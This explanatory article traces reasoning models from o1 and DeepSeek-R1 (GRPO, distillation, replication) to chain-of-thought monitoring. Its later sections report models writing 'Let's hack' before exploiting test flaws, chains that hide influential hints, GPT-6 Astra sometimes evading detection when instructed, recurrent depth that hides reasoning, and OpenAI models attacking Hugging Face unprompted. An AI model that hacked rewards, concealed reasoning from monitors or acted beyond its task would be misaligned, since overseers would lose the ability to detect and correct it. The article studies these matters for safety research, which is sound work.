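Before September 2024, a laboratory considering heavy spending on this kind of training had only the mixed results of methods such as STaR and ReST-EM as evidence. If its own attempt failed, it could not tell whether it had made a mistake or the idea did not work. After o1, it knew that reinforcement learning on chains of thought could work on hard problems, so it had reason to look for a mistake when an attempt failed.

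The plots also gave a rough idea of how much compute helped. Accuracy kept rising with compute, both in training and in answering, but each further gain required multiplying the compute. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* predicted that the plots would become a landmark figure in the history of AI. The sample chains showed competitors that a successful model checked its work and changed course in the middle of a solution. Competitors could not tell from any of this whether OpenAI had rewarded individual steps or only final answers, or whether a separate program had guided the model's search during training.

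Brown told Latent Space about a colleague who had left OpenAI for a competitor before the announcement. This person knew about Strawberry and thought OpenAI was making too much of it. When o1 came out, the competitor's researchers immediately saw it as a big deal and changed their whole research agenda. The story is second-hand, and Brown did not name the competitor. If it is accurate, the competitor employed someone who knew about the project but changed course only when OpenAI published the results.

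## DeepSeek-R1 and the speed of replication

On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched o1's maths scores and that anyone could download. DeepSeek also released a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explaining how it had achieved this. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a revised version in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

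DeepSeek trained two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without imitating worked solutions. R1 went through several more stages of training to make its output more readable and the model useful for ordinary tasks.

### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. It put each training question into a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant thinks about a user's problem before answering, and puts its thinking and its answer inside separate pairs of markers. The template gives no advice on how to think. It works much like "Let's think step by step", and DeepSeek's paper cites the 2022 papers by Kojima et al. and Wei et al.

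The reward followed fixed rules. A maths answer scored 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and software tests checked code. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to use the markers correctly. The quality of the steps did not affect the reward.

DeepSeek avoided verifiers because the model might learn to exploit their mistakes. It also tried judging individual steps and searching through a tree of partial solutions. It found that steps were hard to define and to judge automatically, and that the search had far more branches than in chess. *DeepSeek-R1* reports both failures, which may have kept some readers from repeating them.

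### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek's training algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The company had published it in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on an earlier maths model. The model makes a group of G attempts at each question, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group's. An attempt with reward rᵢ gets an "advantage" of

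Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the answer is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Here is an invented group of five attempts.

| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to each exponent and multiplies: 4 × 3 × 2 | 24 | 1 | +2 |
| Multiplies the exponents themselves: 3 × 2 × 1 | 6 | 0 | −0.5 |
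| Forgets the factor 5: 4 × 3 | 12 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Treats 10 as a prime, with 360 = 2² × 3² × 10: 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Lists the divisors and misses two | 22 | 0 | −0.5 |

The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. Training makes the correct attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whereas STaR discarded wrong attempts. If all five attempts used the markers properly, the second reward would raise every score equally and leave the advantages unchanged.

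The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to increase

J = average over questions of (1/G) Σ [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ].

Here ρᵢ is the attempt's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it, so it starts at 1. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the correct attempt's contribution can rise from 2 to at most 2.4, which stops one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. Dᵢ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. DeepSeek used a small β of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where it started over the run.

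The more common algorithm, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. This is especially hard when the model writing the answer may later revise its earlier steps. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. When DeepSeek compared the two on competition maths, PPO did much worse with its usual settings but almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore made the training easier and more efficient, but other algorithms could probably have worked too.

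If every attempt in a group is right, or every attempt is wrong, each reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about the problem. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one success 81% of the time. At a 1% success rate, that chance falls to 15%, and at 0.1% to less than 2%. Like STaR, the method therefore depends on a base model that already solves some of the problems.

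### What R1-Zero and R1 achieved

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with several attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote among several attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. The first version of the paper, in January, had reported a single-attempt accuracy of 71.0%. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

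R1-Zero's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In one example, the model stopped partway through its algebra, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and restarted the problem.

A change in the training settings may partly explain when these habits appeared, though DeepSeek presents them as something the model developed by itself. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

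R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was weak at tasks such as writing. To make R1, DeepSeek took several thousand of R1-Zero's correct chains and had people and another model rewrite them in a conversational first-person style. It fine-tuned V3-Base on these, then ran reinforcement learning again with an added reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model produced about 600,000 solutions. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other tasks, fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set, and finished with reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

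The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, and with the December 2024 version of o1. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500, competition maths (%) | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
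| Codeforces, share of human competitors beaten (%) | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions (%) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | – |

R1 matched o1 on maths and programming contests but not on science, where R1-Zero did better than R1. Making the model easier to use evidently lowered its scores on some tests. R1 solved 75% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 80% for o1 and 22% for V3. Those problems came out after R1's training, so memorisation can't explain most of its success.

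DeepSeek put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, assuming each graphics processor rented for $2 per hour. That figure excludes the much larger cost of training V3-Base and the cost of earlier experiments on smaller models.

### Copying a reasoning model

DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models from other companies on the 800,000 examples it had used for R1. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. These models had no reinforcement learning of their own but did far better on AIME 2024 than GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%.

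| Model trained on the R1 examples | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 |

The smallest models gained mainly in maths. GPT-4o scored 49.9% on the science questions, ahead of all three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

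DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. For a model of this size, training on a large supply of another model's chains of thought worked better than the reinforcement learning that had produced them. This supports the commercial case for hiding o1's chains.

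Some developers still prefer to avoid distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". The company accepts that copying is faster but argues that the resulting model is harder to steer.

### How long replication took

Several companies released reasoning models in the months after o1. The last column counts from OpenAI's announcement on 12 September 2024.

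| Date | Model | Developer | Days after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, on an older base model than R1 | DeepSeek | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 130 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |

QwQ scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, slightly ahead of o1-preview, but was well behind it on science. R1 was the first publicly downloadable model to match the full o1 in maths.

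Open projects followed R1 much sooner.

| Date | Project | What it did | Time after R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | TinyZero | Reinforcement learning on a number puzzle, with small models | 4 days |
| 31 January 2025 | s1 | Fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions from Google's thinking model | 11 days |
| By 2 February 2025 | R1-V | Reinforcement learning on questions about images, for under $3 | 13 days |
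| By 15 February 2025 | VLM-R1 | A larger project on images and text | 26 days |
| March 2025 | DAPO | Large-scale reinforcement learning on Qwen's 32-billion-parameter base model | About 8 weeks |
| March 2025 | SimpleRL-Zoo | The R1-Zero method on a range of open base models | About 9 weeks |
| April 2025 | DeepCoder | Reinforcement learning on programming, starting from a distilled R1 model | About 11 weeks |

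The shortest lags were 69 days after the secret method, for DeepSeek's preview, and four days after the published one, for TinyZero. That comparison exaggerates the effect of publication, because TinyZero was a small demonstration on a puzzle similar to the Game of 24, whereas DeepSeek's preview was a general reasoning model. s1 relied on distillation, using solutions from a Google model whose reasoning was visible to users, and didn't reproduce R1's training.

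A fairer comparison is between R1 and DAPO, a project by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DeepSeek took 130 days to match o1. DAPO took about eight weeks to score 50% on AIME, using the same Qwen base model that DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning had brought to 47%. By this measure, replication took less than half as long when the method was public, though DAPO reproduced a much smaller experiment than the one that produced R1.

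The projects also had different starting points. DeepSeek had GRPO before o1 existed, so its 130 days don't measure how long it would take to develop the method from scratch. DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024. DeepSeek's description could mean that it ran this experiment before o1's launch, or only that the base model predates o1.

Waiting for a strong base model may have delayed DeepSeek as much as OpenAI's secrecy did. DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1, in December 2024, only weeks before R1 itself. When the open projects started, they already had good base models available. They could also use R1's parameters, as DeepCoder did indirectly, so they were fast partly because DeepSeek had released a working model as well as a description of how to train one.

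If DeepSeek had kept its method secret, other publications would have provided much of the same information. In November 2024, the Tülu 3 project had published a recipe for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 paper, released at the same time as DeepSeek's, also reported success without step verifiers or tree search, so researchers would still have learned that week that a simple approach worked. But Moonshot AI didn't release the model's parameters, so fewer people could have built on its work.

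DeepSeek's paper was nonetheless the one researchers followed. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the AI researcher Huan Sun called R1 "quite influential" and suggested that it may have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 up to that point. This influence shows where researchers got the idea, but not how much later they would have got it without R1.

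### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed. The models' answers got longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. The method began to work with models of 32 billion parameters and more, and DeepSeek concluded that it requires a large enough base model.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B did improve. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version of the same model. Qwen2-Math had trained heavily on mathematics, so it probably solved enough problems at the start to earn some rewards.

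Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training teaches a model anything new. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, and a large k shows which problems a model can solve at all.

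Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with only a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths test, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

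A base model might sometimes reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read its reasoning chains for the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one chain was sound. Programming gives stronger evidence, because code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation had a different effect, as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's chains solved more problems than its base model however many attempts both had.

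These results show that much of the reasoning in such models was already present in the base model. Reinforcement learning is still useful because it can make a model reliable at problems it previously solved only once in 256 attempts, a success rate of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. The largest base model in the maths experiments had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than V3-Base, and Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change the result.

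Later work has supported both sides. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists a 2025 paper on training a model to reason with a single example and a 2026 paper on doing so by adjusting only 13 parameters. One example or 13 numbers can hold very little new knowledge, so the improvements must come mostly from abilities the model already has. In another 2025 paper on the list, subtitled "Your Base Model Is Smarter Than You Think", Karan and Du try to improve reasoning by changing how software samples from a base model.

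By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its base if the problems come in a suitable order. Order could matter because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems may enable it to solve the harder one. *Rewarding the Unlikely*, which the paper cites, tries to stop GRPO from merely reinforcing answers the model already favours.

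Both positions can be true if the outcome depends on the training. A short run on a fixed set of problems mostly makes existing skills more reliable, while a long run on steadily harder problems may build new ones. Guo and colleagues wrote that base models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard problems, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power can bring it out.

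### Step-by-step text in training data

If the base model supplies much of the reasoning, the text it learned from matters. The 2022 papers may therefore have influenced reasoning models indirectly, through their training data. The papers encouraged people to make chatbots explain their answers step by step. Users posted those answers online, companies collected the web pages for training, and the next base models learned to write out steps without any special prompt.

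DeepSeek's paper provides direct evidence for part of this chain. The company says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but noticed that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. It also says the data included a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had seen many examples of step-by-step reasoning, which helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

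V3-Base's training data ended in July 2024, two months before o1's release, so the model can't have learned from o1's output. Any reasoning it learned from OpenAI's models came from earlier ones such as GPT-4. The base model in the Qwen2-Math experiment also predates o1. So by mid-2024, base models could learn long chains of thought without any examples from a reasoning model in their training data, though that data probably included many shorter worked solutions.

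People were writing worked solutions long before chatbots did. AMD's *Pretraining Just Got Smarter* (2025) describes a study by Essential AI of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. The study found that the model could reflect on its reasoning after training on 198 billion tokens, a small part of its full training. The web pages in OLMo-2's main training data come mostly from before 2023, when ChatGPT was only weeks old. Some ability to notice and correct mistakes therefore comes from human-written text, without the influence of the 2022 papers.

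Developers also add reasoning text on purpose. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning to training, in the middle or at the end of a model's development, on data that often includes long chains of thought. Companies disclose little about the middle stage and keep the contents of most leading models' original training data secret, so outsiders can't measure how much step-by-step text they use or how this has changed since 2022.

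DeepSeek's paper reports that the company removed about six million texts in mathematics alone from its data because they contained passages that overlapped with its test questions or their solutions. This suggests that exam-style maths is very common online, but the figure doesn't distinguish worked solutions from bare questions, or human writing from a chatbot's.

Maini (2025) tried to infer the change from how models behave. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* describes the article as measuring the rise of reasoning data in OpenAI's models between June 2023 and August 2025. The article uses the seahorse emoji as a test. No such emoji exists, but chatbots often respond that it does, produce a different animal, identify the mistake and try again. Maini's title describes models without a reasoning mode that have started "thinking out loud", and calls the change in their training data a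 "phase change".

A model that corrects itself mid-reply probably learned to do so from text containing similar corrections. But a company's decision to add such text to its training data would explain an abrupt change better than a gradual increase in such text on the web. OpenAI could have taken the text from its own reasoning models, in which case the habit would be a result of o1 rather than one of its causes.

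The 2022 papers were only partly responsible even for the step-by-step answers that chatbots wrote before o1. OpenAI's own worked solutions and its human raters may also have encouraged chatbots to answer this way. Without the papers, chatbots would probably still have filled the web with worked solutions eventually, though perhaps with fewer by July 2024, when DeepSeek stopped collecting text for V3-Base.

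## Readable reasoning as a safety benefit

A written chain of thought lets people read at least part of how a model reached its answer. If publishing the technique led laboratories to build models that reason in words, it may have made those models safer as well as more capable. Some AI safety researchers wanted models to show their reasoning before Google's paper came out, and one group offered more than a million dollars for data to train them to do so.

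### The Visible Thoughts Project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. On 29 November 2021, two months before Google's paper, MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI hypothesized that training a language model to write out its thoughts would make the model easier to understand, and said this might also make it more capable, "though this is not the goal".

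The project used text adventures in the style of AI Dungeon. MIRI wanted human writers to play the model's part and record what they were thinking as they composed each reply. In the sample, the player has just arrived at a magical academy and hears a shout. The writer notes that the shout came from Morven, a fire mage who has found a zombie, and that the player's roommate Lior recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the story, Lior then hopes aloud that Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire.

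MIRI planned to train a model such as GPT-3 to write thoughts based on the story so far, then use both to write the next passage. Researchers would then edit the thoughts. If they changed a thought and the story changed to match, that would show the thoughts were shaping the output.

MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten games that met its standard, and $1 million for a further hundred. It wanted each game to have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, most of them thoughts, and estimated that writing one would take a skilled writer two months.

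Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that relied on readable thoughts, but wanted evidence about how well such plans could work. He also thought the training might advance AI capabilities, so MIRI had first tried the project privately, in mid-2021. MIRI made it public because the work was going slowly, other people were publishing related results, and any gain in capabilities seemed likely to be modest.

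One reader, a researcher from EleutherAI, objected that models of the time could handle only about 2,048 tokens at once, while each game would run to some 600 pages. Many short games would teach a model more than a few long ones. The organisers replied that long stories are easier to write per step, but agreed to pay proportionally for shorter ones. Another reader estimated the pay for the batch of a hundred games at 3.3 cents a word, when most publications paid 6 to 10 cents. The first ten games paid twice as much as the rest.

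A deeper objection was that the thoughts might reveal nothing, because a model could learn to imitate a writer's notes and a writer's story by unrelated mechanisms. The notes would then read well but play no part in producing the story. Another commenter replied that editing the thoughts would test for this.

In January 2022, MIRI accepted its first partial game, of 266 steps, and paid $5,320 for it. It closed the project in May 2024. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the project had produced neither the dataset nor a person who could build an organisation to produce it, and that the field had moved on. Google had meanwhile used eight short examples to get models to write intermediate steps. But Google's method did not show how far the written thoughts reflect what the model is doing, which MIRI had wanted to test.

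### Why hard problems force reasoning into text

In July 2025, about forty researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations made the best-known case for reading chains of thought, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They proposed that developers use a monitor, an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs of bad intent. Developers could then block the model's action or investigate it.

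The safety argument for readable reasoning starts from the fact that a transformer has a fixed depth, so it has to write tokens and read them back to carry out a long series of dependent steps. If a dangerous plan needs that much reasoning, some of the reasoning has to appear where a monitor can read it.

This does not guarantee that a person could understand the text. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on models learning from human writing and tending to use words in their ordinary senses. They also distinguish between models that need to write their reasoning down and models that only tend to. A model may write out its steps on an easy task that it could do without them. A monitor can benefit from those steps, but the model could stop writing them and still do the task.

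In training like DeepSeek's, most of the reward depends on the final answer, so the model gains little by making its reasoning look good. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

Developers could lose this advantage in several ways. Heavier reinforcement learning may let the chain drift from readable English. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was a mild case. Rewarding a chain for looking harmless could teach a model to leave out the harmful parts of its reasoning. Even training only the final answer to please people may affect the chain, because the same parameters produce both. New architectures might remove the need for models to write out their reasoning.

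DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language put direct pressure on R1's chain of thought, but it made the chain easier to read. Training a model against the step verifiers that OpenAI and DeepMind studied would also put pressure on its chain of thought, although it might make the reasoning sounder.

### Chains that leave out the real reason

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer, and many chains are not faithful. Korbak and colleagues cite several experiments on this. In one, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers, for instance by having the user suggest one. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, yet the models' explanations almost never mentioned the nudge.

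Reasoning models were better at disclosing what influenced their answers, but they still usually left it out. In a 2025 study, Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

These are serious failures for anyone who wants a full explanation of an answer. They are weaker evidence against monitoring for complex plans, because a model needs so little reasoning to follow a hint that it can do so without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms require long reasoning, but they expect exceptions, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work.

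Reading a model's chain of thought can still help a great deal when the chain is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading it can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

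### Can models control what they write?

A model that could control its chain of thought might be able to hide things from a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of this ability. The researchers took more than 13,000 problems from existing tests and added an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase letters. The score was the share of chains that followed the instruction.

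The 13 reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both made control harder. One small model's score fell more than tenfold during training.

OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't keep to lowercase letters probably can't disguise its intentions either. That inference is indirect, because the test measured whether a model would obey a user's odd request, while the worry is that a model might hide something for its own reasons. OpenAI also did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

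They later rose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the model on 3 September 2026, compares three models on chains of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens).

| Model | Chains that obeyed the instruction (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 |

Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary use. OpenAI attributes this mainly to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that left out evidence a monitor needs. Information that testers added to a set of health questions changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that information. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did.

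When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded, but the company found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required. This fits the argument from July 2025 and suggests that the risk lies mostly in harmful acts that take little reasoning. As models improve, however, they can do more without writing out their reasoning, so the range of such acts grows.

OpenAI judges Astra to be better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. However, a drop in flags is harder to interpret when the model is also harder to monitor.

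### Recurrent depth in Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in Astra would make less of the model's thinking visible. The technique, called recurrent depth, runs some layers repeatedly for each token, so part of the reasoning is not written out. Networks that use it are called looped transformers.

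Looped transformers are attractive because they get more processing out of the same parameters. Kahn cites studies in which they matched ordinary transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power. Unwritten reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy.

The amount of reasoning this hides depends on how many steps the model can take between written tokens. A block of 32 layers used twice allows as many as 64 layers used once. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) reproduces his statement and guesses from it that Astra uses three or four loops. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write out its reasoning on hard problems.

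Critics worried more about future models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, noted that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI had set low for now. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Greenblatt feared that later models would do almost all their reasoning without writing it down. It is unclear whether that would be worthwhile. The deepest looped model in the academic literature ran up to 64 loops, but an AI-written survey quoted in the post on Astra's architecture found that the largest looped model used only two.

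Outsiders can test this only indirectly. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test in which models tracked a variable's value through a series of small sums without writing out their reasoning. Astra managed about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol before its success rate fell to 50%. According to the post, this proves nothing by itself, and better training could also explain it. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard measure of how much step-by-step work a model can do without writing it down, to support a call for companies to disclose such information.

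Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the July 2025 paper, which warned about such architectures and asked developers to consider monitorability before adopting them. Three days after the release, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He attributed this to other causes: models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The third cause is hard to separate from recurrent depth, which is meant to get more out of each pass.

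### Does publication deserve the credit?

Publishing chain-of-thought prompting made AI reasoning more readable, and so safer, only if laboratories would otherwise have chosen a method that was harder to read. There is little sign that they would have done so for the first reasoning models. Written steps needed no new architecture, and base models could already produce them. OpenAI had trained models on worked solutions since 2021. According to Pachocki, the first results that gave OpenAI confidence in scaling up reasoning models came in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. The recent academic work on looped transformers began only that year, so a laboratory that wanted long reasoning had no proven alternative to text.

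Safety was not the original reason for having models reason in text. *What is neuralese?*, a 2026 essay critical of OpenAI, calls readability an "accidental safety benefit". Pachocki writes that OpenAI understood the value of monitoring while developing reasoning models, and that this was the main reason it hid o1's chains from users. That may explain why OpenAI tried to keep the chains readable, but it doesn't suggest that OpenAI had been about to choose something other than text.

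The case for publishing chain-of-thought prompting is stronger if the alternative was a much larger model that answered immediately. Such a model would have done all its reasoning internally, whereas prompting put some of the reasoning into words that people could read. But OpenAI had already concluded in 2021 that getting good results from size alone would be extremely expensive, so it had a reason to look for another method even without the publication.

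A reasoning model's chain is most informative when training rewards only the final answer, a practice the 2022 papers also didn't supply. Training pushes an ordinary chatbot to make everything it writes look helpful and harmless, including its explanations of its steps. Rewarding only the final answer relieves much of that pressure. DeepSeek did more than the prompting papers to spread this practice, but it did so because learned verifiers were easy to exploit, not to keep the reasoning honest.

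Publication can more plausibly be credited with the research on monitoring. Because the prompts were public and worked on models anyone could pay to use, university researchers could show as early as 2023 that the models' explanations left things out. Laboratories then had a common technique to discuss, and their staff could agree in public on what would undermine it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Slashdot, describes a "taboo" that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked to establish. If each company had kept its method secret, outsiders would have found it much harder to notice when one of them broke the taboo.

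Open publication can also spread methods that make reasoning less readable. The Information reportedly compared Astra's design to one that academic researchers had published in 2025. Any laboratory that wants to try recurrent depth can start from their paper, though the resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI took the idea from them.

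## The dispute over whether publication sped things up

In February 2023, a year and a half before OpenAI released o1, AI safety researchers argued on LessWrong about whether publishing chain-of-thought prompting had sped up AI progress. The argument began on 15 February with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay from Conjecture, a London AI safety company. Andrea Miotti, who later founded the campaign group ControlAI, wrote the essay with a co-author who signed as "remember".

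### The exchange

The essay argued that people who think advanced AI has more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe should not speed up AI without overwhelming evidence that doing so makes it safer. Some of these people had defended speeding up AI by pointing to capability overhangs, which are gaps between what existing systems could do and what anyone has got them to do. GPT-3 had one for the 19 months that Matuschak counted between the GPT-3 paper and Google's. On this view, it is safer to find out early what models can do, because if overhangs build up, somebody may close them suddenly and surprise the world.

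Conjecture replied that closing an overhang amounts to making AI more capable sooner, and gave chain-of-thought prompting as its example. The technique had taken "a few years" to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon. Once it was public, laboratories began to fine-tune models on it. Conjecture concluded that the delay before the technique became widely known had "drastically slowed down progress".

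The main reply in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* apparently came from Paul Christiano, who had helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and whose views the essay criticised. He doubted that the idea came from AI Dungeon, and thought it became popular when models such as PaLM became good enough to use it. He called it "just the thing you try" to get a model to do maths, and said that laboratories had discussed it many times. He therefore thought the delay had almost no effect on when advanced AI would arrive, and that any effect came from investment. He also asked what large gain anybody had got from fine-tuning on chains of thought, since ChatGPT didn't depend on it.

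Conjecture's side replied that publication had sped up progress in two ways. It said that many groups had used chains of thought to fine-tune their models, PaLM being the biggest public example. It also said that the technique made models look more impressive, which brought in customers, attention and money, and that these would compound. It had heard the AI Dungeon story from "a variety of sources", who also said that people had kept the idea from spreading. These sources may not all have been independent, because the main support for the story is a remark about EleutherAI's unreleased discoveries by Connor Leahy, who was Conjecture's chief executive.

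Both sides got some of the history wrong. Eighteen months, not a "few years", passed between the first posts and Google's paper. Google had only prompted PaLM with chains of thought; the model it fine-tuned on them was Flan-PaLM. The other side was wrong to suggest that the technique had to wait for PaLM, since the original GPT-3 was already good enough to benefit from it.

Christiano's claim about discussions inside laboratories had better support. He left OpenAI early in 2021 and could not have seen all of them, but slides that Parascandolo showed in 2024 suggest that OpenAI staff were testing such prompts in 2021.

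### What compounding does to a head start

Conjecture's main argument for taking small accelerations seriously was a graph of two rising curves of AI capability, one with a small early boost. The boosted curve reached a red line marking the first "lethal" AI much sooner than the other.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected that the boost was not small. He said it equalled a third to a half of the time left before the red line, or as much progress as everyone else combined would make in that time. Another commenter noticed that the boosted curve was about twice as high as the other, so the "small" discovery had doubled AI capability at once.

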